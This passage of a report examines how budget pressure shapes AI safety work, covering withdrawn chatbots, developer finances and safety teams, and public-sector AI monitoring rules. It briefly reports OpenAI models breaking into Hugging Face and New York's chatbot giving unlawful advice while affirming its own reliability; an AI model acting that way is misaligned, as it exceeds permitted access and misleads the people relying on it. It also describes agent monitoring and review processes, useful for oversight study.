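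The chatbot was closed because the hospital had to decide after the first year whether to double the licences. The project team compared the costs (licences, secure hosting and support staff) with the low use, noted that other systems already did much of the same job, and recommended closure. Management agreed, and the chatbot shut down on 28 February 2025. The study gives no cost figures, so other hospitals can't use it to judge what level of use is too low. Still, the scheduled licence decision made managers consider closing the system, which seven months of missing roster data had not done.

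#### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. In March 2024 reporters found that it wrongly said employers could take their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare cases. Days later Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

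The city put a more prominent warning on the page telling users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. This is the least expensive form of human approval, and it relied on shopkeepers to check answers to questions they had asked because they didn't know the law. When the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

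The city also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes. According to the New York City Comptroller, the city widened the range again in 2025, and the office in charge had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

At a press conference on 28 January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible saving to help close a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after reading the reporting on the chatbot. The city had taken it down by 4 February, about 22 months after the first reports of unlawful advice. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* (2026) describes the message that replaced it, which sent visitors to the city's main website.

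The budget was a weak reason to close the chatbot. Mamdani put its cost at around half a million dollars, about 0.004% of the budget gap, and conceded that saving this amount would not cover the gap. The saving may have been even smaller, because closing the chatbot doesn't recover the nearly $600,000 reportedly spent on building its foundations. The chatbot's unlawful advice was a much better reason to close it, and had been public since March 2024.

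### What withdrawal costs

When a system is withdrawn, staff have to return to another way of working, and some may have lost skill or speed. The only evidence for this in the radiology survey is one person's account, but such losses are easy to check for before the switch-off by having staff work without the tool for a few days. The chatbot's users adjusted more easily because most had already moved to the roster app and shared folders.

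When an agency withdraws an AI system, its duty to keep records conflicts with its duty to delete data. *Statement 40* of the Australian Government's technical standard for its agencies requires a decommissioning plan that complies with the rules on keeping AI records, analyses the effect on services and provides for telling people in advance. *Statement 41* requires agencies to wipe storage and end cloud services so that no data remains there. An agency therefore has to export what it must keep, and confirm that it can read the copy, before it wipes anything. If the system includes AI agents, the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* also requires agencies to shut down each one securely.

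The staff time needed to withdraw a system is easy to underestimate. The Southeast Asian hospital's team was still holding review meetings in September 2025, nearly seven months after the shutdown. If the hypothetical hospital had to retrain 400 users for an hour each at $100 an hour, and pay an analyst $6,000 for a month's work on records and accounts, it would spend $46,000, more than half of the $80,000 it was trying to save. Any such estimate is a guess, because Wang and Wang found only one case of a hospital permanently closing an operational AI system, the Southeast Asian chatbot, and that case didn't include the cost of withdrawal.

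### Why systems stay on, and how to stop it

An unchecked system keeps running unless somebody decides to close it, which means admitting a failure, upsetting users and finding money for the shutdown. Promises of improvement can also delay closure. One of Adams's advisers compared the New York chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that got better with use.

Organisations do close AI systems, but seldom because the checks have lapsed. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes American health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that their record software had made redundant. *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists high maintenance costs and a lack of maintenance skills among the reasons for abandoning AI. It also cites Johnson and colleagues' study of 40 public cases, which found that abandonment typically followed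 a campaign against the system. Public cases are bound to include more closures that followed campaigns than quiet ones, but they suggest that a harmful system without vocal critics could last a long time. The Los Angeles school district was an exception, switching off Ed on the day the system lost its moderators.

With an expiry date, permission to use a system ends on a set day unless somebody renews it and attaches recent test results. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees American federal agencies, set a similar rule for "high-impact" AI. Agencies had to apply minimum safeguards, including testing and monitoring, by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying can be legitimate, but it is also the obvious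 way to avoid the rule, so someone other than the system's owner should decide how risky the system is. An expiry date can also cut off a system that patients depend on, so the review has to start months before that date, or even earlier if an indicator of declining safety work passes its trigger.

An organization can reserve money in advance to cover the cost of withdrawing a system. Wang and Wang recommend that contracts and pilot plans provide for a funded transition period and say who will handle data export, record-keeping and continuity of care. For the hypothetical hospital, reserving $46,000 over a four-year contract takes $11,500 a year, or about 3% of the tool's cost. The money should be held outside the department that runs the tool, because a department short of funds will spend it.

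Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* advises hospitals to name one person responsible for monitoring, which helps only if that person can act on the results. In American federal agencies, only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that the agency must publish each waiver and report it to the Office of Management and Budget. Nobody seems to have tested whether these rules get unsafe systems closed sooner. New York's experience suggests that whoever launched a system should not decide whether to close it. Adams had presented the chatbot as a success and kept it, while Mamdani had no stake in it and closed it within five weeks of taking office.

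## How commercial developers respond to financial strain

New York City saved money by closing its chatbot, but a company that sells AI loses revenue when it withdraws a system or releases one late. It therefore has to weigh that loss as well as the cost of the safety work.

### What pushes safety work down and what protects it

For the developer of an advanced model, delay probably costs far more than testing. Suppose a new model will bring in an extra $1 billion a quarter (an invented figure). Two more weeks of testing would then cost about $154 million in lost revenue, or $11 million a day. Cottier guessed that thorough testing of the most advanced models would cost only millions of dollars a year. A rich developer therefore has little reason to run fewer tests but a strong reason to hurry them.

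Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that new models drive use and revenue. It also wrote that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Some of the revenue from a delayed model arrives later, unless customers move to a rival in the meantime. Moving would be easy for many of Anthropic's largest customers, which have no long-term contract and can cut or stop their spending, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports.

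A serious failure is expensive too. If one would cost the company $10 billion in lost customers, damages and fines, two more weeks of testing would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of such a failure by about 1.5 percentage points. But a company can estimate the cost of delay fairly well and can only guess at how much money the extra testing would save. The calculation also leaves out harm to people who never sue.

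Customers give developers some reason to spend on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. However, customers can reward only the safety work they can see, and they can't see when a test has been shortened. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The company would find it hard to refuse if either insisted on seeing test results before each release, but also if either insisted on getting the model early.

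The law can make failures more expensive for developers. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic earned $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so its maximum fine would be about $1 billion. Lawsuits and repairs add to the cost. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

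Companies sometimes accept large costs for safety or security. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand exceeded its capacity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, and neither company has published what its delay cost.

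Going public adds investors who want growth. Anthropic has tried to limit their influence by giving its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and it warns shareholders that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. This arrangement lets the founders put safety first but doesn't require them to. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* points out that Anthropic released its most powerful model yet ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi reads the prospectus as a promise to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

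### Strain in a growing company

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that the company usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices.

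The loss is a poor sign of financial strain, though. The quarter's costs included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the reported loss every quarter for decades.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason to worry. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. According to the draft prospectus, around 80% of the commitments either can't be cancelled or must be paid whether or not the company uses the capacity.

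Commitments like these can force a developer to cut spending when revenue grows less than expected. Suppose a hypothetical developer had revenue of $6 billion last year and expects $10 billion this year. It budgets to spend all $10 billion, with $7 billion going to computing that it can't cancel and $3 billion to everything else, including $300 million for safety work. If revenue comes in at $9 billion, the company has grown by half, but to avoid a loss it has to cut $1 billion from the $3 billion it can still change. If it spreads the cut evenly, safety work loses a third of its budget, or $100 million. A company with $132 billion in the bank can accept the loss instead, but one that depends on frequent funding rounds may not be able to.

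Rapid growth can also limit safety work, even when a developer has plenty of money. Anthropic acknowledges in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing, money and skilled researchers. When customers want more computing than a developer has, every safety experiment uses capacity the developer could have sold.

Staff can also run short. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" security projects from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted to put the resources into another goal that it judged would do more for safety. That judgment may have been right. Money was probably not the obstacle, since the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. An outsider who saw only the delay could easily have mistaken it for the result of a budget cut.

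### Four conditions for calling a change a budget response

A company may shrink a safety team because it is short of money. It may also do so because managers think the work is unnecessary, because people fell out, or because software now does the job. An outsider can reasonably blame the budget if all of these hold:

- The company was under documented financial strain at the time, such as heavy losses without the cash to cover them, or a failed funding round.
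- Its safety resources fell by a measured amount, counted in staff, hours, computing or testing time.
- They fell by more than resources elsewhere in the company.
- No other explanation fits the facts better.

The strictest of these comparisons is with the rest of the company. It shows whether managers singled out safety work or cut every department. A company that halves every department in response to its budget also makes its users less safe, but singling out safety work is more worrying because it would probably happen again in the next downturn.

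Failing the test doesn't clear a company, since a condition often goes unmet only because outsiders don't have the numbers. A company that publishes nothing, for example, can never meet the second condition.

### What companies disclose

Published accounts contain almost no usable information on safety spending. Anthropic devoted roughly 80 of the 261 pages of main text in its draft prospectus to risks but did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. It wrote that the returns on that spending are unclear. The press has reported that the company's headcount was about 5,300 in September 2026, up about 170% in a year, but that figure covers all staff. OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta each report research and development as a single total, which is too broad to track spending on a team of 90 people.

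The best figure is one that Anthropic published outside its accounts in September 2026, the share of its research computing that went to safety work during one week in July. The share was about 6% overall and about 12% within the research that AI carries out itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so the true share may be higher. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

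One week of figures can't show a trend, but Anthropic intends to publish them regularly. Readers will have to watch the total as well as the share. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 329% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to about 4.3 times as much. If research computing grew at that rate, the safety share could fall from 6% to 1.4% with no cut in the amount of safety computing. Whether that would count as a decline depends on how much the need for safety work grew. A company with four times as many AI agents to watch needs more monitoring, though probably not four times as many researchers.

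Anthropic reports that its monitoring software flags one or two in every 1,000 records of its agents' work for further review, and that about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers. These figures would be more useful if the company also published the age of the oldest unread case.

All these figures come from the company they describe. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can verify its safety practices and monitor such figures. If it does, and its rivals follow, outsiders could check for the first time whether measured safety resources have fallen.

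Outsiders have also tried to estimate the safety share from what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects the title and date of each company's research output, has a Gemini model estimate from the title whether the work concerns safety, and fits a curve to the share over time. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with the others, because an index of papers is not equivalent to the front page of a company website. A bigger problem for detecting cuts is that the share depends on what companies keep secret. If a developer stops publishing its work on capabilities, its measured safety share rises even if it does no more safety research.

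### Six cases

No case below meets all four conditions. X, formerly Twitter, comes closest, and it is also the one case where a regulator could demand the numbers.

| Case | Documented strain | Measured fall in safety resources | Larger fall than elsewhere | A better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X cuts trust and safety staff, 2022–23 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: the new owner wanted less moderation |
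| OpenAI shortens its tests, 2025 | Heavy losses, but ample new funding | Yes, in time | Unknown | Yes: a race to launch |
| OpenAI splits up its preparedness team, 2026 (disputed) | No | None reported | Unknown | Yes: reorganisation |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, 2026 | No | Three people | Unknown | Yes: a dispute about trust |
| Google moves its responsibility team, 2026 | No | None reported | No | Yes: reorganisation |
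| Meta parts with the Virtue AI team, 2026 | No | Yes, after a recent rise | Unknown | Probably: a failed working arrangement |

#### X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 in a deal that left the company with about $13 billion of debt. Within days, Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Large job cuts followed.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, legally required the company to answer questions about staffing and published the answers in January 2024. Trust and safety staff worldwide, including contractors, had fallen by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. Trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55. The company had lost 52% of the moderators it employed directly but only 12% of those it hired through contractors. Its median response to complaints of hateful conduct had become 20% slower for public posts and 75% slower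 for direct messages.

Those are serious cuts, but the rest of Twitter shrank at least as much. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the workforce had gone from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a fall of roughly 80%. The engineers were cut by about the same proportion, and the directly employed moderators by less. Musk had also bought the company partly to loosen its rules on speech, and might have cut moderation even if it had been making money, so we can't tell from these figures how much financial strain contributed.

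X's later history is also inconclusive. The regulator had already fined the company A$610,500 in October 2023 for failing to properly answer questions about child sexual exploitation, and a court upheld the penalty a year later. Musk's AI company, xAI, took over X in 2025 and has since become part of SpaceX, which investors valued at $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026. In January 2026 British and European regulators opened investigations after Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced sexualised images of real people. X's owner could easily afford moderators by then, so a lack of money can't be the main reason for this failure, though it may explain why X lost its safety engineers three years earlier.

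#### OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of a new model in 2025 expected to have less than a week. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

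OpenAI sharply reduced testing time, which is a safety resource. It was also losing billions of dollars a year, but it had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, so it could have paid for longer tests. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Their account is consistent with pressure to avoid delays, and so is OpenAI's own explanation, because automation saves time as well as money. Developers can evidently reduce safety work even when they have plenty of money, and a test for responses to budget pressure will miss those reductions.

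The evidence of a cut is weaker for the preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes the decision as part of a "streamlining" process. OpenAI denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It named research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe senior staff handling each subject within the wider safety organisation, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries, however, that no single team now has the whole picture.

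OpenAI showed little sign of financial strain. Its annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion, and it had just completed a share buyback worth nearly $7 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Its ethics chief and a safety leader had recently left, but so had its chief operating officer, and its chief revenue officer was about to leave. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives managers a reason to simplify the organisation even when money is not short.

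OpenAI had reorganised its safety work before. When an earlier head of preparedness stepped down, a spokesperson described the work as spread over several teams, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In the Italian news report *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Adnkronos lists three other teams concerned with long-term risk that OpenAI had dissolved since 2024, and doubts that this is a coincidence. Adnkronos may well be right, because repeated closures during two years of rapid growth suggest that such teams have little protection inside the company, which is a different problem from lack of money. The same report adds that the head of the preparedness team has stayed on to work on the dangers of self-improving AI.

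The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026 is not about money. Korbak said the only reason the company gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. The Indian Express (2026) prints both statements, and OpenAI has not published its evidence.

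If the researchers are right, the harm could be worse than that of a small budget cut. A company of that size can easily fill three vacancies, but frightened colleagues may stop reporting faults or talking to evaluators. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, so its spending on safety could rise even as staff shared less information.

#### Google and Meta

In August 2026, news emerged that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026)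 reports concerns inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

Budget pressure is an unlikely reason for the move, since Google is one of the world's most profitable companies and nobody has reported that the team lost posts. The staff's concern is still reasonable, because a risk assessor who reports to the company's heads of government relations may find it awkward to write down something a government would want to know. On the other hand, leaving DeepMind puts some distance between the assessors and the people who build the models. Whether the move helps or harms depends on who can overrule the team, which can't be learned from a headcount.

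In June 2026, Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses and built safeguards for them. They had left by 2 October. A spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned." People Matters reports that Meta attributed the split to differences in working approaches and said it remained committed to safety work.

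Meta lost a specialist safety team that it had in July, but it hired that team after May, so it may have no fewer safety staff than it had in May. Meta has not published the team's size or whether it replaced them, and four months is too short for most teams to have taken over work that would stop when they left. Since Meta was investing heavily in AI throughout, there is no reason to prefer a budget explanation to the company's own.

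### What airlines and workplaces add

Researchers have measured the effect of financial strain on safety in industries that have to record their accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the group. This correlation could partly reflect bad management, which can cause both losses and accidents.

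*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) combined the injury records of American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after sudden drops in its cash flow, and fell after sudden gains. Bad management doesn't explain why a windfall would make a workplace safer, so money itself probably matters. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. Cutting safety spending therefore seems to hurt even shareholders, and companies short of cash seem to do it anyway because they save money immediately and don't bear the cost until later.

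The same reasoning should apply to AI, but mainly to small companies. Anthropic has enough cash to keep testing through many bad quarters, but Character.ai and the start-up that supplied Los Angeles with its school chatbot did not. The airline result for smaller carriers is consistent with this. A hospital that buys from a small vendor therefore has more reason to worry about budget cuts than one that buys directly from a leading developer, although the leading developer may be more tempted to rush a launch.

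The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to AI developers, and it would be hard to measure among them. Airlines can't easily hide a crash, and employers have a legal duty to record injuries, so Rose, Cohn and Wardlaw could count outcomes. Nobody keeps a comparable record of harmful AI answers. The sample would also be small. Thirty-five airlines over 30 years provide up to 1,050 yearly observations, but five leading AI developers over four years provide 20, far too few to separate the effect of strain from other changes.

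Testing the products directly could fill part of the gap for smaller vendors. Suppose a researcher ran 1,140 private test cases on each of 50 vendors' products every quarter and recorded each vendor's finances. The computing would cost about $105,000 a round at $1.84 a run, and the tests would usually detect a rise in one vendor's failure rate from 2% to 4%, but not a smaller one. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% would take about 81,000 runs per product each round, or roughly $150,000 per vendor. The researcher could pool the financially strained vendors and compare them with the rest, but would still have to find out which ones were strained, and most are private companies that publish no accounts.

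## How public organisations respond, and how they compare with companies

Public organisations have to publish their budgets and answer to auditors, so outsiders can trace their cuts more easily than those of private AI vendors. The causes of cuts also differ, because a public body can lose funding when a grant ends, a vote comes late or a new government wants fewer staff, even in a year when more people than ever use its services.

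### How public money runs short

Legislatures usually fund public bodies one year at a time, through appropriations that set a sum, a purpose and a deadline for committing the money. A draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would give the International Trade Administration, an American agency that promotes exports, $590 million for the fiscal year ending on 30 September 2027. The agency could keep $102 million of that for another year, but would have to commit most of the rest by the deadline or lose it.

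The draft is dated 12 November 2026, six weeks after that fiscal year began. When Congress is late with the budget, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending and rules out most new projects. An agency can then keep paying its AI analysts but may be unable to sign a new monitoring contract. Without a stopgap, much of the government shuts down, as it did for 43 days in late 2025. AI systems may keep running during a shutdown while the people who check them stay at home, and at two dangerous answers a day, the hospitals' assistant would give 86 in 43 days.

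Managers also have to plan without knowing next year's budget. In May 2026 a House committee approved a 31% cut to a group of science agencies that includes NIST. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports the vote and predicts that later negotiations will soften the cut and that stopgap funding will last into the autumn or beyond. Cautious managers in that position leave posts vacant, so safety work can shrink before Congress enacts a cut.

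A hiring freeze removes whichever jobs people happen to leave. Suppose four specialists each do one safety task that nobody else can do, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. Over a two-year freeze there is a 73% chance that at least one task loses its only specialist.

Many public bodies also have legal duties that they can't drop, such as paying pensions or treating emergencies. These duties protect part of the budget, as the hypothetical hospital's fixed licence did, and safety work usually falls in the unprotected part unless a law requires it. A cut is harder to absorb late in the year, because less unprotected money is left. If the duties take 80% of the budget and half of the unprotected money has been spent by midyear, a 5% cut to the whole budget then takes half of the unprotected money that remains.

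### Launching from one fund and checking from another

Governments often pay for new technology from special funds and expect ordinary budgets to cover the upkeep. Ministers can announce a launch with a set date and a known price, but upkeep has to be funded in every later budget. Accounting rules add to the split. In Britain, for example, capital budgets pay for equipment and separate day-to-day budgets pay for staff.

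America's Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects of all kinds, shows how uneven such money can be. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), Congress gave the fund $25 million a year from 2019 to 2021, added a one-off $1 billion in 2021 and took back $100 million in 2024. For 2026 the fund got $5 million. It has put more than $1.1 billion into 74 projects, and since May 2025 it has favoured projects whose agencies repay in full. An agency that repays $10 million over five years gives up $2 million a year of its ordinary budget, just as it starts paying for upkeep.

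Expiring budgets also push organisations towards things they can buy quickly. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that American agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average earlier week. Technology projects bought at the end of the year got substantially lower quality ratings. An agency can buy a software licence in the last week, but it can't hire an analyst, whose salary would also come out of later budgets.

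Suppose a grant pays the full $400,000 annual cost of the hypothetical hospital's tool for two years. In the third year, the cost moves to an ordinary technology budget of, say, $4 million. The hospital then has to cut a tenth of its other technology work or spend less on the tool, and the safety work is again the easiest part to cut. If the same $800,000 had covered half the cost for four years, the hospital would have had to find $200,000 in the first year, when it could still decline the tool.

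### Public bodies that use AI

#### Chest scans in England

In mid-2023 NHS England set aside £21 million, about £318,000 per trust, to help 66 hospital trusts buy AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, follows the programme through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three regional networks studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, and 43 were by June 2025.

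Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the delay. Winter had already stretched the trusts' staff, unsuccessful bidders disputed the decisions, and in some networks each trust negotiated its own contract. The fund could pay for software at once but couldn't quickly provide radiologists and IT staff with time to install it. Some of the same people will presumably have to monitor the tools. Delay also shortens the period of use that a fixed-term grant covers. A network whose two-year grant began in July 2023 and whose tool went live in January 2025 would get only six months of funded use.

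Every trust in a network uses the same tool, so they can pool some of the monitoring. But the networks in the study chose only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid, so one supplier's failure would affect many trusts.

Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, evaluated the programme more broadly, but the trusts started too late for them to study the tools in daily use. NHS England required trusts to report figures on the tools' effects, including a baseline from before the launch, which eight of the eleven networks had submitted. Trusts' ability to measure these effects depended on their data, resources and staff capacity. The researchers also reviewed 114 articles on AI in radiology and found a gap in the evidence on whether such tools last. Nobody therefore knows yet whether the trusts will keep monitoring the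 tools once the launch money is gone.

In June 2026 the UK government announced another £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every trust in England by 2029. If all of it were split evenly among the 58 acute trusts outside the first fund, each would get about £345,000. That is close to what the first fund provided per trust, and it would leave nothing for running costs at the first 66. The announcement includes no figure for monitoring. Matthew Hopkins of the NHS Alliance said in the announcement that long-term success depends on sustained capital funding, but capital funding pays for equipment and connections rather than for the people who review results. One trust has already withdrawn a chest X-ray tool, according to the staff survey by Packer and colleagues.

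#### American agencies' duty to monitor

Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires American federal agencies to safeguard their high-impact AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test these systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible", in a way that can detect changes to the system, its data or its setting. If an agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it has to test the model another way, such as by sending it queries.

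OMB allows two exceptions. Pilots of limited scale and duration need to apply the safeguards only where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must recertify the waiver every year. A shortage of money is not a listed ground for a waiver. OMB provides no money in the memorandum and tells agencies to allocate appropriate resources themselves.

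An agency that can't afford to monitor a system may find it cheaper to relabel it as not high-impact than to stop using it. The table shows the status of some agencies just after the 3 April 2026 deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | High-impact AI | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 systems in use | Reported on the safeguards for all 90; retired four others or moved them back to development |
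| Labor | 1 | Reported all safeguards in place |
| NASA | 1 | Still developing monitoring procedures; no completed independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Some safeguards missing; relabelled another system as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 in use before the deadline | Relabelled both as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Health, Justice, Commerce, Transportation | Varies | No public update |

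These are the agencies' own statements. When Congress's auditor, GAO, checked earlier inventories of federal AI, 15 of 20 agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate data.

Some relabelling is sensible, as the Energy Department's two systems were general Microsoft assistants for office work and building chatbots. The overall figures are harder to judge. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory, and Government Executive (2026) puts 445 of them in the high-impact group. Agencies ruled out another 110 that fell into categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, or about a fifth of the 555 candidates. High-impact uses made up 12% of the inventory, down from about 16% under the previous administration's similar labels. Nearly half of that fall comes from NASA, which began to include research projects and so reported 425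 uses, up from 18 the year before.

The health department labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The health department is the oddest case because OMB presumes that AI with a significant effect on health is high-impact. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

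Almost no agency has used a waiver. One of the few waivers covers a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department doesn't consider high-impact anyway. Waivers may become easier to get. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification presumably still applies to high-impact systems. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office has also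 issued guidance that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact.

It is unclear how much of this is due to money. The 43-day shutdown pushed back the deadline for the AI inventories from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days when the April deadline passed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies knew the deadline was coming. Brookings lists limited staff capacity and funding problems among the causes of slow federal AI adoption, so both probably limit monitoring too. But part of Homeland Security awarded a $125 million contract for monitoring individuals in September 2026, so the department could have chosen to pay for more checks.

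The demand for monitoring is likely to grow. Veterans Affairs lists 215 high-impact AI uses in its inventory, but only 90 are in service. If safety work on each of those 90 cost $120,000 a year, as in the hypothetical hospital example, the total would be $10.8 million, more than the annual budget of the federal centre that tests advanced AI models.

### Public bodies that test AI for others

Staff losses at a public testing organisation affect people who never deal with it, including patients at hospitals that can't afford their own tests. Two American testing organisations lost staff in 2025, and what followed differed from the first reports.

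#### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, including AI that reads scans. In February 2025 it dismissed roughly 700 people as part of a government-wide drive to cut staff. *FDA scrambles to rehire entire teams overseeing medical devices* (Perrone, 2025) reports former officials' estimate that more than 220 of those dismissed worked in the device centre, about a tenth of its staff. The government chose people who were still on probation, usually in their first two years, because they were easier to dismiss. The FDA had recently been hiring for AI and digital health, so the cuts affected those fields even though nobody had targeted them.

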